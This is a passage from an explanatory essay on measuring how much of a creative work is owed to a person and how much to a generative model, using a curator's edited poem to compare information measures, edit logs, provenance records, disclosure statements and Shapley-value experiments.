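Douer and Meyer calculated the responsibility of an ideal operator, who knows how good the machine is and uses its advice sensibly. When the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from harmless objects, her responsibility falls below 20%. When it's more than three times as good, her responsibility is close to zero, although she still makes every final decision. But if she and the designers disagree strongly about how bad different mistakes are, she relies less on the machine, and her responsibility can rise to between 40% and 50% even if the machine is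 three times as good.

This measure counts decisions made after the model has produced its output, which the prompt-based formula leaves out. Suppose the model sorts the 64 station poems into 32 that it would print and 32 that it wouldn't. The curator decides on each poem and matches the model's choice on 28 in each group. Half of her decisions are "print", so H(Z) is 1 bit. Given the model's choice, the probability that she chooses differently is 1/8, so about 0.54 bits of uncertainty remain. Her responsibility is 54%, although she departed from the model's choice on only eight poems.

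If she had ignored the model and tossed a coin for every poem, her responsibility would be 100%. The measure was meant to separate the operator's influence from the machine's, not to reward good decisions. It also averages over many decisions and assumes that the operator and the machine don't change over time, so it can't assess a single poem. Douer and Meyer's result for operators with different priorities does apply to curators, though. A curator whose taste matches the model's will mostly approve what it would have approved, so her judgement will make little difference, however good it is.

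### The shortest set of instructions

In *Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (2022), Scheffler, Tromer and Varia wanted a test that courts could use to decide whether one work borrows too much from another. They rejected mutual information because it requires probabilities for all the works that somebody could have made, and a court has only the two works. They also rejected counting the edits that turn one text into the other, because a copyist could inflate the count by translating the text or shuffling its parts.

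One method compares the lengths of computer programs. The person alleging copying presents the shortest program she can find that produces the disputed work with access to the original. The accused presents the shortest program that produces it without the original's protected parts. A program's score is its length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time, so that neither side can win with a tiny program that tries every possibility. The second score minus the first is the amount that the original saved. Both programs can use facts and other unprotected material without adding to their scores.

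Scheffler and colleagues use the example of a telephone directory published by Feist. Of its 46,878 listings, 1,309 were identical to listings in a directory by a company called Rural. Names and numbers are facts, so both programs are given them, and having Rural's directory makes the program almost no shorter. The result is close to zero, in line with the US Supreme Court's 1991 decision that Feist hadn't infringed. No general method can find the shortest possible program, so Scheffler and colleagues rely on the two sides to search for short ones, since each has a reason to look hard.

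The same subtraction can divide up the information in the station poem if the 64 generated poems take the place of the original and the printed poem takes the place of the disputed work. A compression program that shares the language model can store a text in about as many bits as its surprisal, so surprisal can stand in for program length. Both calculations take the curator's prompt as given. Without the 64 poems, the printed poem takes 252 bits for the 84 unchanged words and 48 for the new lines, or 300 in all. With them, it takes 6 bits to identify the chosen poem, about 6 to identify which two of its 12 lines the curator replaced, and 48 for the new lines, or about 60 in all. The generated poems therefore account for about 240 bits, or 80%, and the curator for the other 20%.

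This calculation includes both her pick and her edit, but her prompt now counts for nothing because both sides were given it. It also uses the language model's probabilities again, which Scheffler and colleagues had hoped to avoid. Random words still raise the curator's share because they take a lot of space to store. Replacing the same two lines with words picked at random from the list of 16,384 would raise her share from 20% to about 50%.

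### A stronger evaluator

Xie and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues both relied heavily on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. A stronger evaluator would probably assign fewer bits to most texts, but that alone doesn't show whether a person's share would rise or fall. Suppose it assigned the chosen poem 360 bits without the prompt. If it also made much better use of the prompt and assigned only 240 bits with it, the curator's share would rise from 25% to 33%. If it assigned 290 bits with the prompt, her share would fall to 19%, though her work would be the same in both cases.

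The direction is easier to predict for scores that use a baseline. A larger model is more likely to have memorized who was arrested in Venezuela and where, so the article's score would probably drop. Sharma and colleagues also treat content as available to a model if the model can easily find it with its tools. An evaluator that could search the web might therefore give most published reporting a score near zero, partly because it would find the reporter's own article.

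The opposite error occurs when the generator is stronger than the evaluator. Qwen's articles scored 0.5 when Llama evaluated them, although no person had added anything to them. Text from a leading current model might be even less predictable to Llama, and the measure would attribute the difference to whoever typed the headline. Using the same model to generate and evaluate would avoid this, but Xie and colleagues note that services such as ChatGPT don't release the probabilities that the calculation needs. The companies could do the calculation themselves, and Sharma and colleagues suggest scoring each text with several models.

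The choice of evaluator should matter least for details that no model could have learned or looked up. If the curator had written in her prompt that the last stationmaster kept dog biscuits under the ticket window, both a weak and a strong evaluator would have given that detail a low probability, at least until the newsletter went online and models could find it there.

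## What can a record of the process show?

The information measures need little more than a text, a description of the input and a model to score them with. A *process record* is a log of the prompts, outputs, choices and edits that led to a work, and it contains much more. For the station poem, it would hold the curator's prompt, all 64 poems, her choice of one, and both versions of the two lines she rewrote. Four different histories can end in the same printed poem, and anyone with the record would know which one had happened, but using that history to work out shares of the credit is harder.

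### Counting the edits

The simplest method compares the model's draft with the printed poem. The curator's new lines contain 16 of the 100 words, so her share is 16%. *Edit distance*, also called Levenshtein distance, is slightly more precise. It is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. If five of her 16 words were already in the same places in the model's lines, the distance is 11 and her share drops to 11%.

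Machine translation researchers have long used a version of this, because many translators now do post-editing, which means correcting a machine's draft instead of starting from the original. Their measure, HTER (human-targeted translation edit rate), is the smallest number of edits needed to turn the draft into the corrected text, divided by the length of the corrected text. HTER counts moving a phrase as one edit, so if the curator had only swapped two neighbouring eight-word lines, it would count one edit, while plain edit distance could count as many as 16.

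Neither number measures how an edit changes the meaning. Suppose the model's poem contains the line "Nobody waited for the last train", and the curator considers two ways to change it.

| Edited line | Word edits | Edits divided by words | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody waited for the last train | 1 | 0.17 | reversed |
| No passengers awaited our final service | 6 | 1.00 | almost none |

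The one-word edit changes the poem's subject from a neglected station to a loved one, but it scores a sixth as much as a rewording that most readers wouldn't notice.

Edit counts are also a poor guide to effort. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on post-editing and reports that a small change can take a lot of judgement while a large one can be mechanical. Fixing a bad draft can take longer than translating from scratch, and editors sometimes keep its mistakes because the wording is already there. Researchers in that field therefore measure time and thinking separately from typing. Edit distance doesn't even capture all the typing, since it would be zero if the curator tried ten versions of a line and then went back to the model's.

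Good selection can lower the score too. A curator who finds a poem that needs hardly any changes gets almost no credit for her edits, while one who picks a weak poem and repairs it gets a large share.

### Timing, pauses and voice

The same study deals with audio description, the spoken narration that tells blind and low-vision people what is happening in a video. A describer writes the words, but also decides when each clip of narration plays, whether the video pauses for it, and whose voice reads it. Text comparison misses all of these except the words, so the researchers devised the *Multi-Dimensional Contribution Index*. For each clip in the AI's draft, they calculate how much of it the person kept, from 0 to 1:

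R = 0.45 × text + 0.45 × timing + 0.05 × playback + 0.05 × voice

Playback means whether the video pauses. The text score is 50% edit distance, 40% similarity of meaning and 10% similarity of style, with both similarities computed from embeddings. The AI's overall share is the average of R over all the clips, weighted by word count, and clips that the person deleted or added count as zero. The person gets the rest.

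The formula also works for several people. Suppose the AI has 93% and the first editor 7%, and a second editor then keeps 80% of their joint version. The second editor gets 20%, the AI's share shrinks to 74.4%, and the first editor's shrinks to 5.6%.

In a test of the index, 30 beginners each described five short YouTube videos. They wrote one description from scratch and started the others from AI drafts. Some drafts came from the bare prompt "describe the scene", and others from a prompt that included professional guidelines and context from the video.

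| | Bare-prompt drafts | Guided drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI share | 67% | 93% |
| Average time | 31 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Clips deleted per session | 11.3 | 1.1 |

The same people used the same editing program throughout, so their share rose from 7% to 33% mostly because the AI had given them worse drafts. Much of the extra contribution was cleaning up those drafts. Of the 664 clips people deleted from the bare-prompt drafts, 83% repeated what a neighbouring clip already covered. The researchers acknowledge that a high score can reflect repetitive edits that need little judgement.

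The index correlated slightly better than edit distance with the time people spent (rank correlations of 0.71 and 0.68). Time spent is evidence of effort but doesn't show how good the decisions were.

In one origami video, the draft told viewers to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video showed a turn of 90 degrees, and only one of 13 editors corrected it. The correction changes two characters out of 25. Even if the meaning score fell to 0.95, R would be about 0.97, so the editor would get 3% of the credit for the clip.

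The weights can also give the AI more than half the credit for a clip that contains none of its words. If an editor replaces every word but leaves the timing, playback and voice alone, R is still at least 0.55. If she deletes the clip and types the same new words into a fresh one, she gets all the credit. In the study, 11 of the added clips were rewordings of this kind. The editors had no reason to seek a higher score, but people would quickly learn to do this if the index decided their pay. The researchers set the weights by consulting experts, and they say the weights still need checking against describers' own sense of effort and ownership.

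### Who set the requirements?

Comparing versions of a text can also miss where its ideas came from. A student might type every word of an essay whose argument a chatbot proposed, while another might plan everything and use the chatbot as a typist. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, built a system called CoTrace to separate such cases. It uses language models to analyse the transcript of a conversation in four steps:

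1. A model reads the conversation a few turns at a time and splits each message into single actions, such as asking, suggesting or drafting. It labels each action as *shaping* (proposing goals, ideas or constraints), *executing* (carrying them out) or neither, and links it to the outcome it serves, such as a poem for the newsletter.
2. For each outcome, a model lists the *requirements*, which are the smallest conditions that somebody could check with a yes or no. It notes which actions created, revised or deleted each one.
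3. The system then looks for earlier actions that led to each requirement. It uses embeddings to drop turns on unrelated subjects, and a model judges whether each remaining action had a direct influence (scored 4 or 5), an indirect one (1 to 3) or none.
4. The system adds up the scores for each speaker, keeping shaping and executing separate.

The curator sent only one prompt, so CoTrace would have little to trace in her case. Suppose instead that she had talked the poem over with the model, and that the shaping scores came out like this:

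| Requirement | How it arose | Curator | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is about the closed station | she asks for it | 5 | 0 |
| It doesn't rhyme | she reads a rhyming draft and objects | 5 | 0 |
| It mentions the stationmaster | the model asks whether to include any staff, and she names him | 5 | 3 |
| It has 12 lines | the model proposes this and she goes along with it | 0 | 5 |
| Total | | 15 | 8 |

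The model did 8/23 of the shaping, or about 35%. Its rhyming draft also influenced her, since she might never have thought about rhyme without it, but points for writing a draft would count toward execution instead.

Kim and colleagues ran CoTrace on 638 real conversations between people and chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The models did 11–26% of the shaping, depending on the task, and nearly all of the executing. They rarely set the overall aim, but their share grew as the goals became more specific and was largest for individual requirements. Late in the data-analysis conversations, the models created more requirements than the users did.

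The researchers examined 30 requirements that users had created under the model's indirect influence, and 18 were responses to a draft, a plan or other material the model had supplied. A curator who doesn't know what she wants until she sees it works the same way, and CoTrace at least records that the user and the model influenced each other.

The shares also depend on how the software communicates. In simulations where a model played the user, vague requests raised the assistant's share of the requirements from 31% to 70%, which seems fair because a vague user leaves more decisions to the assistant. But the share also rose from 24.5% to 42.9% when the researchers made the assistant send a message before each use of a tool. CoTrace counts only what somebody states in the conversation, so an assistant that makes decisions without stating them will seem to have contributed less.

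### A model as the judge

One of the researchers checked a sample of CoTrace's results by hand and found that 97% of the goals, 92% of the requirements and 95% of the influence labels were valid. These percentages cover only the items CoTrace extracted, so they don't show how many requirements it missed. Most of the wrong influence labels credited the wrong speaker, which is the most important mistake when measuring credit.

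The choice of judge made a bigger difference. The researchers normally used GPT-5.2 to extract the requirements. Its requirements overlapped by 70% with those Claude 4.5 Sonnet extracted, but by only 28% with those from Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama model found about 2.7 times as many requirements as GPT-5.2 and traced 77% of them to the assistant, compared with GPT-5.2's 37%. The same conversation could therefore give a curator a very different share depending on the judge.

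Kim and colleagues also corrupted up to 30% of the judge's labels at random, and the models' average share of the shaping moved by less than one percentage point. This suggests that random mistakes have little effect on an average over hundreds of conversations, because they mostly cancel out. It is much weaker evidence that the share measured for a single conversation is reliable, and a judge's consistent bias towards one speaker won't cancel out in either case.

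People can check a judge's work more closely than this. For the audio descriptions, Do and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify why editors made many of their changes, and two researchers then reviewed every label. This much checking is practical for a study but would be a lot of work for a newsletter.

### What people did when they saw the analysis

Ten people tried CoTrace on their own conversations. Each planned one trip with a chatbot and one with another person. They rated their contribution to the chatbot session from 1 to 5, then rated it again after seeing CoTrace's analysis. Their ratings of how much of the execution they had done fell by 1.8 points on average. Their ratings of how much they had shaped the goals rose by only 0.2 on average, although the typical participant's rating moved a full point up or down. One participant agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily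 make the micro decisions".

Kim and colleagues interpret this as people correcting a mistaken view of their own work, but acknowledge that participants may instead have moved towards the numbers on the screen. Showing some people deliberately wrong scores would help tell these explanations apart, but the study didn't include that test.

Another participant had asked the model for a list of things to do and picked from it, and objected that CoTrace gave them no credit for the execution. "I guess it doesn't see the cognitive work of choosing between the items," they said. The station curator has the same complaint, since her choice of one poem from 64 would appear in the transcript, if at all, as a short message naming the poem she wanted.

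Even a full account of who did what may not settle how much credit the work deserves. Two graduate students, acting as teaching assistants, used CoTrace to examine the same student's conversations with a chatbot. They largely agreed about how the student had used the chatbot, but one gave the assignment 0 and the other left its original mark of 100.

### Recording the writing as it happens

CoTrace works from a transcript, but other systems record the writing itself. An early and influential example is the dataset in *CoAuthor* (Lee, Liang and Yang, 2022), which records 63 people writing with GPT-3 over 1,445 sessions that anyone can replay. *Ink and Algorithm* (2024), a later study of the data, counts 830 creative and 615 argumentative sessions, with 13 types of event logged down to the keystroke, including insertions, deletions and requests for a suggestion. GPT-3 is long out of date, but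 the dataset shows in detail how people accept, change and ignore a model's suggestions.

*Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) compares the text an AI inserts with the author's own typing, which it divides into bursts wherever the author pauses for two seconds. It also measures how much of the AI's text survives into the finished piece. For the station poem, the survival rate depends on whether we count only the draft she picked or all 64. About 84% of the picked draft survived, but if every poem had 100 words, only 84 of the 6,400 words the model wrote reached the newsletter, or 1.3%. The smaller figure takes her rejections into account, but it would also fall if she generated extra poems and didn't read them.

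Some tools show writers the record and leave people to judge the credit. *The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) presents HaLLMark, a text editor that highlights words the AI wrote in orange and those it influenced in green, with a timeline of the person's writing and prompts. According to *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (2024), writers felt it would help them be open with others about their use of AI. HaLLMark would colour ten lines of the station poem orange. The two rewritten lines are harder to classify, because the curator typed them herself but wrote them to replace lines she disliked, so the AI arguably influenced them.

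*Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) explains why saving the versions before and after a change isn't enough to show how the change was made. One person might correct a misspelt word, and another might delete it and separately write a replacement that happens to be the correct spelling. The saved versions would be identical. Xiao's system, Reactant, therefore collects evidence during the work. The writer places each request in the document beside the passage it concerns, and the AI agent carries it out and submits a list of what it added, deleted and transformed. A program checks that this list produces the new text, but it can't check the agent's claim that a particular new word came from a particular old one.

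Reactant treats any change that someone makes outside the system as an "unbound interval", a gap in the record with a beginning and an end. This is an honest way to handle unlogged work, but the curator rewrote her two new lines by hand, so they would fall into such a gap. The system would have both versions of the lines but no record of why she changed them.

### Provenance that travels with the file

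Records like these usually stay in the program that made them. The best-known standard for attaching a history to a file comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Software that follows the standard adds a list of the steps it took, such as creating or editing a picture, and signs the list digitally so that later tampering can be detected. The list can identify a picture as the output of a trained model or as a composite that includes such output, but it doesn't divide the credit between the person and the model. Someone who spent a week repainting a generated image could end up with a similar label to someone who spent a minute. The history is also easy to lose, since a screenshot of the picture won't carry it.

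Watermarks, hidden signals that a generator puts into its output, show even less about the process. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, argue that these signals don't weaken in proportion to a person's edits. Meta's image watermark stays in place however much an artist reworks the picture, while Google's text watermark becomes much harder to detect after a heavy rewrite. Labels based on watermarks would therefore give the artist too little credit and the writer too much. Germani and Spitale want people to be open about how they made a work instead.

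### Staged work and private drafts

A person can fake a record of the process. The station curator could ask a chatbot on her phone for a finished poem, then type it into a logged editor by hand, with pauses and a few false starts. The log would look as if she had composed the poem herself. She could similarly raise her CoTrace score by getting ideas from one chatbot and presenting them to another as her own requirements.

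*Humanly* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem with a writing platform that logs typing, pasting, AI assistance and the moments when a writer leaves the window. When the writer finishes, the platform issues a signed certificate with a summary, a replay and the rules that applied. Because AI agents can now operate a keyboard, it also includes a detector that estimates from keystroke rhythm and editing patterns whether a person did the typing. In tests, the detector could distinguish people from an agent using GPT-5.5. It can't catch the curator with her phone, because she does the typing herself. The signature doesn't help either, because it protects the certificate from later changes but doesn't prove that all the work took place on the platform.

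A log is just as likely to understate the curator's contribution as to overstate it. She may have worked out her two lines while walking past the empty station, and the log would contain only 30 seconds of typing.

More detailed logs are more convincing but also more intrusive. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 30 people in each of three roles. People who read the certificates rated them 4.36 out of 5 for fairness and trust. Writers gave 3.73 on questions about accountability, proof of authorship and anxiety over recording, and some were uneasy about being recorded so closely. A poet might reasonably not want an editor to see every bad line she tried. She could share only the summary, but then the editor would have to trust the software that wrote it. Kim and colleagues say tools like theirs are most appropriate when people have agreed to the use of their logs.

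### Describing the work in words

Aliabadi, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used Co-Scientist, an AI system from Google, to obtain the new mathematical results in *Extremal Chowla Sets and Their Linear Analogues*. They list 16 parts of the paper and say what the AI and the mathematicians each did. For example, the AI found the main simplification for finite groups, and the mathematicians checked the proof and tidied it. For the results about limits, the AI suggested directions, and the mathematicians supplied or substantially repaired the proofs. They give this list instead of estimating that, say, "approximately 80%" of the useful content came from the AI, because they consider such estimates too subjective to treat as measurements.

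By that list, the AI contributed to 15 of the 16 parts and the people contributed to all 16, an overlap that a split adding up to 100% can't show.

Tian and Narayanan (2026) argue about information theory in *From Formulation to Articulation* that a percentage has no stable meaning until somebody says what it is a percentage of. Measuring by time, text, proof steps, originality or importance can give different answers. The station curator's share is 16% of the words, 25% of the information by the prompt formula, and about 20% if we instead count the bits for her pick and her new lines. All three numbers could be right because they measure different things.

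Contributions also depend on one another. A person may reformulate a problem in a way that lets the AI produce a lemma, which the person then needs to finish the proof. The length of a contribution doesn't indicate its importance. A short lemma deserves a prominent mention if it removed the main obstacle, as does a one-word edit that reverses a poem's meaning.

Tian and Narayanan recommend describing the role of AI at each stage of the work:

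- who formulated the problem
- whether the researchers used a single prompt, a long exchange or an automated search to solve it
- who checked the reasoning and any calculations
- who turned the result into an explanation that people can follow

They applied this scheme to 24 recent results, relying mostly on what the researchers had made public. People had formulated the problem in all 24, but in 11 the published account was too vague to show how the researchers had used the AI to find the solution.

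One sentence would be enough to describe how the station poem was made: "I asked a chatbot for 64 poems about the station, chose one and rewrote two lines." It mentions the choice, which most of the numbers leave out, and it is shorter than an explanation of any of the formulas. It wouldn't help an editor who had to split a fee, and readers could still disagree about what the curator's work deserved, as the two teaching assistants did.

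Researchers can still count descriptions like this. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) covers all 32,944 mathematics papers submitted to a preprint server between March and August 2026. AI use was disclosed in 3,575 of them, about one in nine, and 1,225 papers reported AI involvement in constructing proofs. These figures show how often mathematicians disclose giving AI a particular task, but not how many did so without mentioning it.

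The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) asks mathematicians to include a section in their papers disclosing the tools they used. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, endorses this and includes a one-sentence disclosure that AI helped to search the literature, generate diagrams, autocomplete text and turn lecture slides into a paper. Readers learn which jobs the AI did but not how many of the sentences it completed.

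Tao also suggests a test that doesn't depend on any record, which is that authors shouldn't publish a result if they can't give a clear, expert talk about it. The curator's equivalent would be to explain why the two lines had to go and the other ten could stay. But this tests whether she understands the poem, and she could pass even if she had hardly changed it.

A statement in words is also easy to slant. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) warns that if mathematicians value a theorem less because AI helped to prove it, authors will have a reason to describe its history selectively, and honest authors will lose out. The curator might likewise prefer to say "written with a little help from a chatbot". If she has kept the record, the newsletter's editor can compare that phrase with the 64 poems and the two rewritten lines, without working out a percentage.

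## What would the work have been without the person or the model?

Even a complete record of the station poem covers only what happened. How much the curator's choice or the model's draft mattered depends on what the newsletter would have printed without it. Philosophers and statisticians call this hypothetical outcome a *counterfactual*. Drug trials estimate one by comparing patients who took a drug with similar patients who didn't.

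On this approach, a party's contribution is the difference between the result with that party and the result without it. With a person and a model there are four cases to compare:

- neither takes part
- the person works alone
- the model works alone
- they work together

Only one of the four cases happens for each poem, so we have to estimate the other three. Suppose a panel of judges scores poems for the newsletter from 0 to 10. With neither the curator nor the model, there is no poem, so the score is 0. The curator alone would write a poem that scores 4. The model alone, given only a bare request (the replacement-level baseline), would write one that scores 5. The poem they made together scores 7.

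The simplest calculation is to remove one party from the finished poem and see how far the score drops. That drop is the party's *last-in difference*, the amount it adds when the other is already there. The person's is 7 − 5 = 2 and the model's is 7 − 4 = 3. These add up to 5, which leaves 2 of the poem's 7 points unassigned, because either party could have supplied those points without the other. Crediting each party with its solo score instead gives 4 + 5 = 9, which counts those 2 points twice.

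### Averaging over both orders

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group achieves among its members. The members join one at a time, and each gets credit for what it adds on arrival. Since the order affects the amounts, a member's *Shapley value* is its average credit over all possible orders, of which there are only two when the group has two members.

| Order of joining | Person adds | Model adds |
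|---|---|---|
| Person, then model | 4 | 3 |
| Model, then person | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 4 |

The person gets 3 points and the model 4, which together make 7.

The averaging may look arbitrary, but it follows from four conditions that many people would accept. *SHAPE* (2022), which applies the method to AI systems that combine several kinds of input, explains that no other division meets all four:

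- the credits add up to the total
- parties that always contribute equally get equal credit
- a party that never adds anything gets nothing
- if the total is the sum of two separate scores, each party's credit is the sum of its credits for the two

These conditions give the person 3 points and the model 4 without any averaging. The scores split into three parts: 4 points that appear whenever the person takes part, 5 that appear whenever the model does, and −2 that appears only when both do, since 7 = 4 + 5 − 2. The model adds nothing to the first part, so the person gets all 4 points, and likewise the model gets all 5 points of the second. The person and the model are interchangeable in the third part, so each loses 1 point.

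### A stronger model

Suppose the curator switches to a better model, which scores 6.5 alone and 7.5 with her. Her last-in difference falls from 2 to 1, and her Shapley value falls from 3 to (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. The model's rises from 4 to (6.5 + 3.5)/2 = 5. Her idea and care are the same and the poem is slightly better, but her share of the credit falls from 43% to 33%.

Real data show the same effect. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People answered some questions alone and others with one of two models. Alone, GPT-4o got 71% right and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got 39%. When people worked with the models, this 32-point gap shrank to about six, so the person's last-in difference was about 26 points smaller with the stronger model, and the person's Shapley value about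 13 points smaller. Neither the questions nor the models are close to current creative work, but the arithmetic applies to any task where the person makes up for some of the weaker model's failings.

Whether credit should move this way depends on what the credit is for. If the newsletter's editor is deciding whether to keep paying a curator, the fall in her credit is useful, because losing her would now do less harm to the poems. It is also correct as a measure of causal contribution. But creative credit depends on the qualities of what she did, and those haven't changed. Similarly, a resident poet's verses don't get worse when a gifted poet moves to town, even if the editor needs them less.

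The rule also rewards some odd behaviour. If the curator used a poor model that scored 1 alone and 5 with her help, her Shapley value would be 4, so she would earn more credit for a worse poem. If a model scores 8 alone and she lowers the score to 7 by spoiling two good lines, her last-in difference is −1, but her Shapley value is still (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. She gets this credit because she could have written a poem scoring 4 by herself, even though she didn't. An editor who wants to know whether the curator improved the model's draft should use the last-in difference.

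One remedy is to compare every curator with the same reference model, much as economists state prices in the money of a fixed year. A curator's credit would then stay the same when a company released a better model. After a few years, though, the comparison would be with a model that nobody used.

### Crossing curators with models

An experiment could estimate the scores that can't be determined from a single poem. Forty curators might each make several poems with each of four models, in what statisticians call a *crossed* design. The curators would also write some poems unaided, preferably first, so that the models' ideas don't influence them. Each model would also answer the bare request. As a control, a program would send the curators' prompts, pick one of the outputs at random and edit nothing. Judges would rate all the poems without knowing where they came from.

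The control separates the effect of the prompts from the effect of the choosing and editing that follow. If the random picker beats the bare request, the prompts helped, and if a curator beats the random picker, her choosing and editing helped. Here is a made-up example with three curators and three models, where each number is an average over many poems.

| | Weak model | Middling model | Strong model |
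|---|---|---|---|
| Curator A | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Curator B | 5.5 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Curator C | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Random choice | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The three curators' scores average 7. Curator A averages one point more than that, and the weak model averages 1.5 points less, so A with the weak model should score 6.5. The actual score is 7, and the extra half point is an *interaction*, an effect specific to that pairing. The squared distances of all the scores from 7 add up to 20.5. Differences between models account for 13.5 of this (66%), differences between curators for 6 (29%) and interactions for 1 (5%).

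These percentages describe how much this group of people and models varied, not how much credit each deserves. If all three curators had been as good as A, the curators' percentage would have been zero, even though each of them would have beaten the random picker by two points on average. The bottom row of the table shows how much each curator improves on random picking. A adds 3 points to the weak model and 1 to the strong one, and C adds nothing to any of the models.

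Each curator would need several poems per model, because with only one, an interaction between curator and model looks the same as luck. Riedl and Weidmann had this problem with their data, so they tested for patterns instead, such as whether some people gained more than others from the AI on hard questions. They found no sign of this. Each participant worked with only one of the two models, so the study can't show whether particular people suit particular models.

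They did separate each person's ability to solve problems alone from the ability to solve them with a model, and the correlation between the two was only 0.34. If the same is true of poetry, the curator's unaided score only weakly predicts what she adds as a curator, though it makes up half of her Shapley value.

### Experiments with all three arms

An *arm* of an experiment is a group that works under one set of conditions. To estimate both parties' last-in differences, a study needs an arm for people alone, one for the model alone and one for the two together. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment on creative writing, in which some writers received story ideas from a language model and others worked unaided. Six hundred evaluators read 293 stories and rated those with AI ideas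 as more creative, better written and more enjoyable. The gains were largest for the less creative writers, but the stories with AI ideas were also more alike. The experiment had no arm for the model alone, so it could estimate what the model added to the writers' work but not what the writers added to the model's.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23). MIT Sloan identified content creation as a task where the combination was more promising. Most of the systems were not generative, so the analysis is weak evidence about today's models.

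The same researchers have since built a pipeline of AI agents that finds new experiments and extracts their results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI, and the pattern has held. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments). A negative number here means that, on average, adding the party that was weaker alone made the result worse. On creation tasks, people and models scored about the same when they worked alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so most of this research can't estimate what the person added.

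These averages mix speed and accuracy with creative quality, but a few recent experiments compare people alone, AI alone and the two together on a creative task. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) had 879 people and GPT-4o pass short stories around a grid for 25 rounds. Each contributor chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it. Some grids contained only people, some only copies of the model and some an equal mix.

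Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, collected 4,400 very short stories and imaginative hypotheses, such as why the stars might be going out one by one. In one part of the study, GPT-5.4 wrote hypotheses alone or drafted them for people to finish. The results are for groups in which only about half the members used the AI, but average quality rises in proportion to the number of users, so we can calculate what the score would be if everyone had used it. The table below gives those scores, with people alone set at 1, next to results from Shiiku's experiment and from the writing chains Li and colleagues ran with GPT-4 Turbo.

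| | Person alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiiku and colleagues, stories (1 to 5) | 2.48 | 3.57 | 2.33 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, hypotheses (person alone = 1) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Li and colleagues, stories (1 to 7) | 4.35 | 5.10 | 4.54 to 5.33 |

The person's last-in difference is about −1.2 in the first row and −0.4 in the second. In the third, it ranges from −0.6 when people revised to +0.2 when they only gave feedback, and none of that row's differences from the all-AI chains was statistically clear. So in these tasks, raters on average liked the model's work at least as much without the person. But the person's Shapley value in the second row is (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3 of the 1.2 points, or a quarter of the credit, if the score with neither party is zero.

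The people in these experiments were mostly paid strangers with a short task and no stake in the result, unlike a curator who cares about her station. The judges were not experts. None of the three studies had a random-choice control, so they can't separate the effect of choosing from the effect of writing.

*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2024) comes closer to a curator's working conditions. In the study, 285 students each wrote a 1,000-word story unaided and then another with ChatGPT 3.5. One group could only accept or reject what the model produced at each stage, a second planned the story and left the drafting to the model, and a third worked with the model throughout. The change in score from the unaided story to the assisted one was 0.43 points lower, on a seven-point scale, in the accept-or-reject group than in the third group. The students who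 had written best unaided lost the most from being able only to accept or reject. This suggests that skilled people contribute less when they have fewer ways to use their skill. But ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and the study had no model-only arm, so we can't tell whether even the third group improved on what the model would have written alone.

### A share from resemblance

Nguyen and colleagues also use their experimental arms to estimate the model's share of the joint works, without any ratings. They treat the joint works as a blend of what people write alone and what the model writes alone, and find the weight λ on the model's writing that best reproduces the distances between the texts' embeddings. A higher λ means the joint works have moved further from human writing towards the model's.

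Suppose two texts by people working alone are 0.6 apart on average, and a person's text and a model's text are 0.8 apart. If the joint texts are on average 0.75 from the people's texts, then λ, the model's influence, is 0.75, because 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.75. The actual calculation fits three such distances at once across four tasks. The model's estimated influence was higher when it controlled the final text, as expected, which is some evidence that the method works.

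The method gives one figure for a whole way of working and can't assess a single poem. It would also miss most of the curator's effort. She picks one of the model's poems, so however well she chose, the text would still resemble the model's work, and λ would be close to 1.

### Which "without" counts?

The example at the start assumed that without the model the curator would have written a poem of her own, but she might have printed a photograph of the station or left the space blank. The model's solo score also assumes that someone else would have asked it for a poem, although the decision to have one was hers. The table keeps the joint score at 7 and changes only these assumptions.

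| Assumption | Person alone | Model alone | Person's value | Model's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She writes her own poem, or someone else asks the model | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Without the model she writes nothing | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Without her nobody asks the model | 4 | 0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Both of the last two | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

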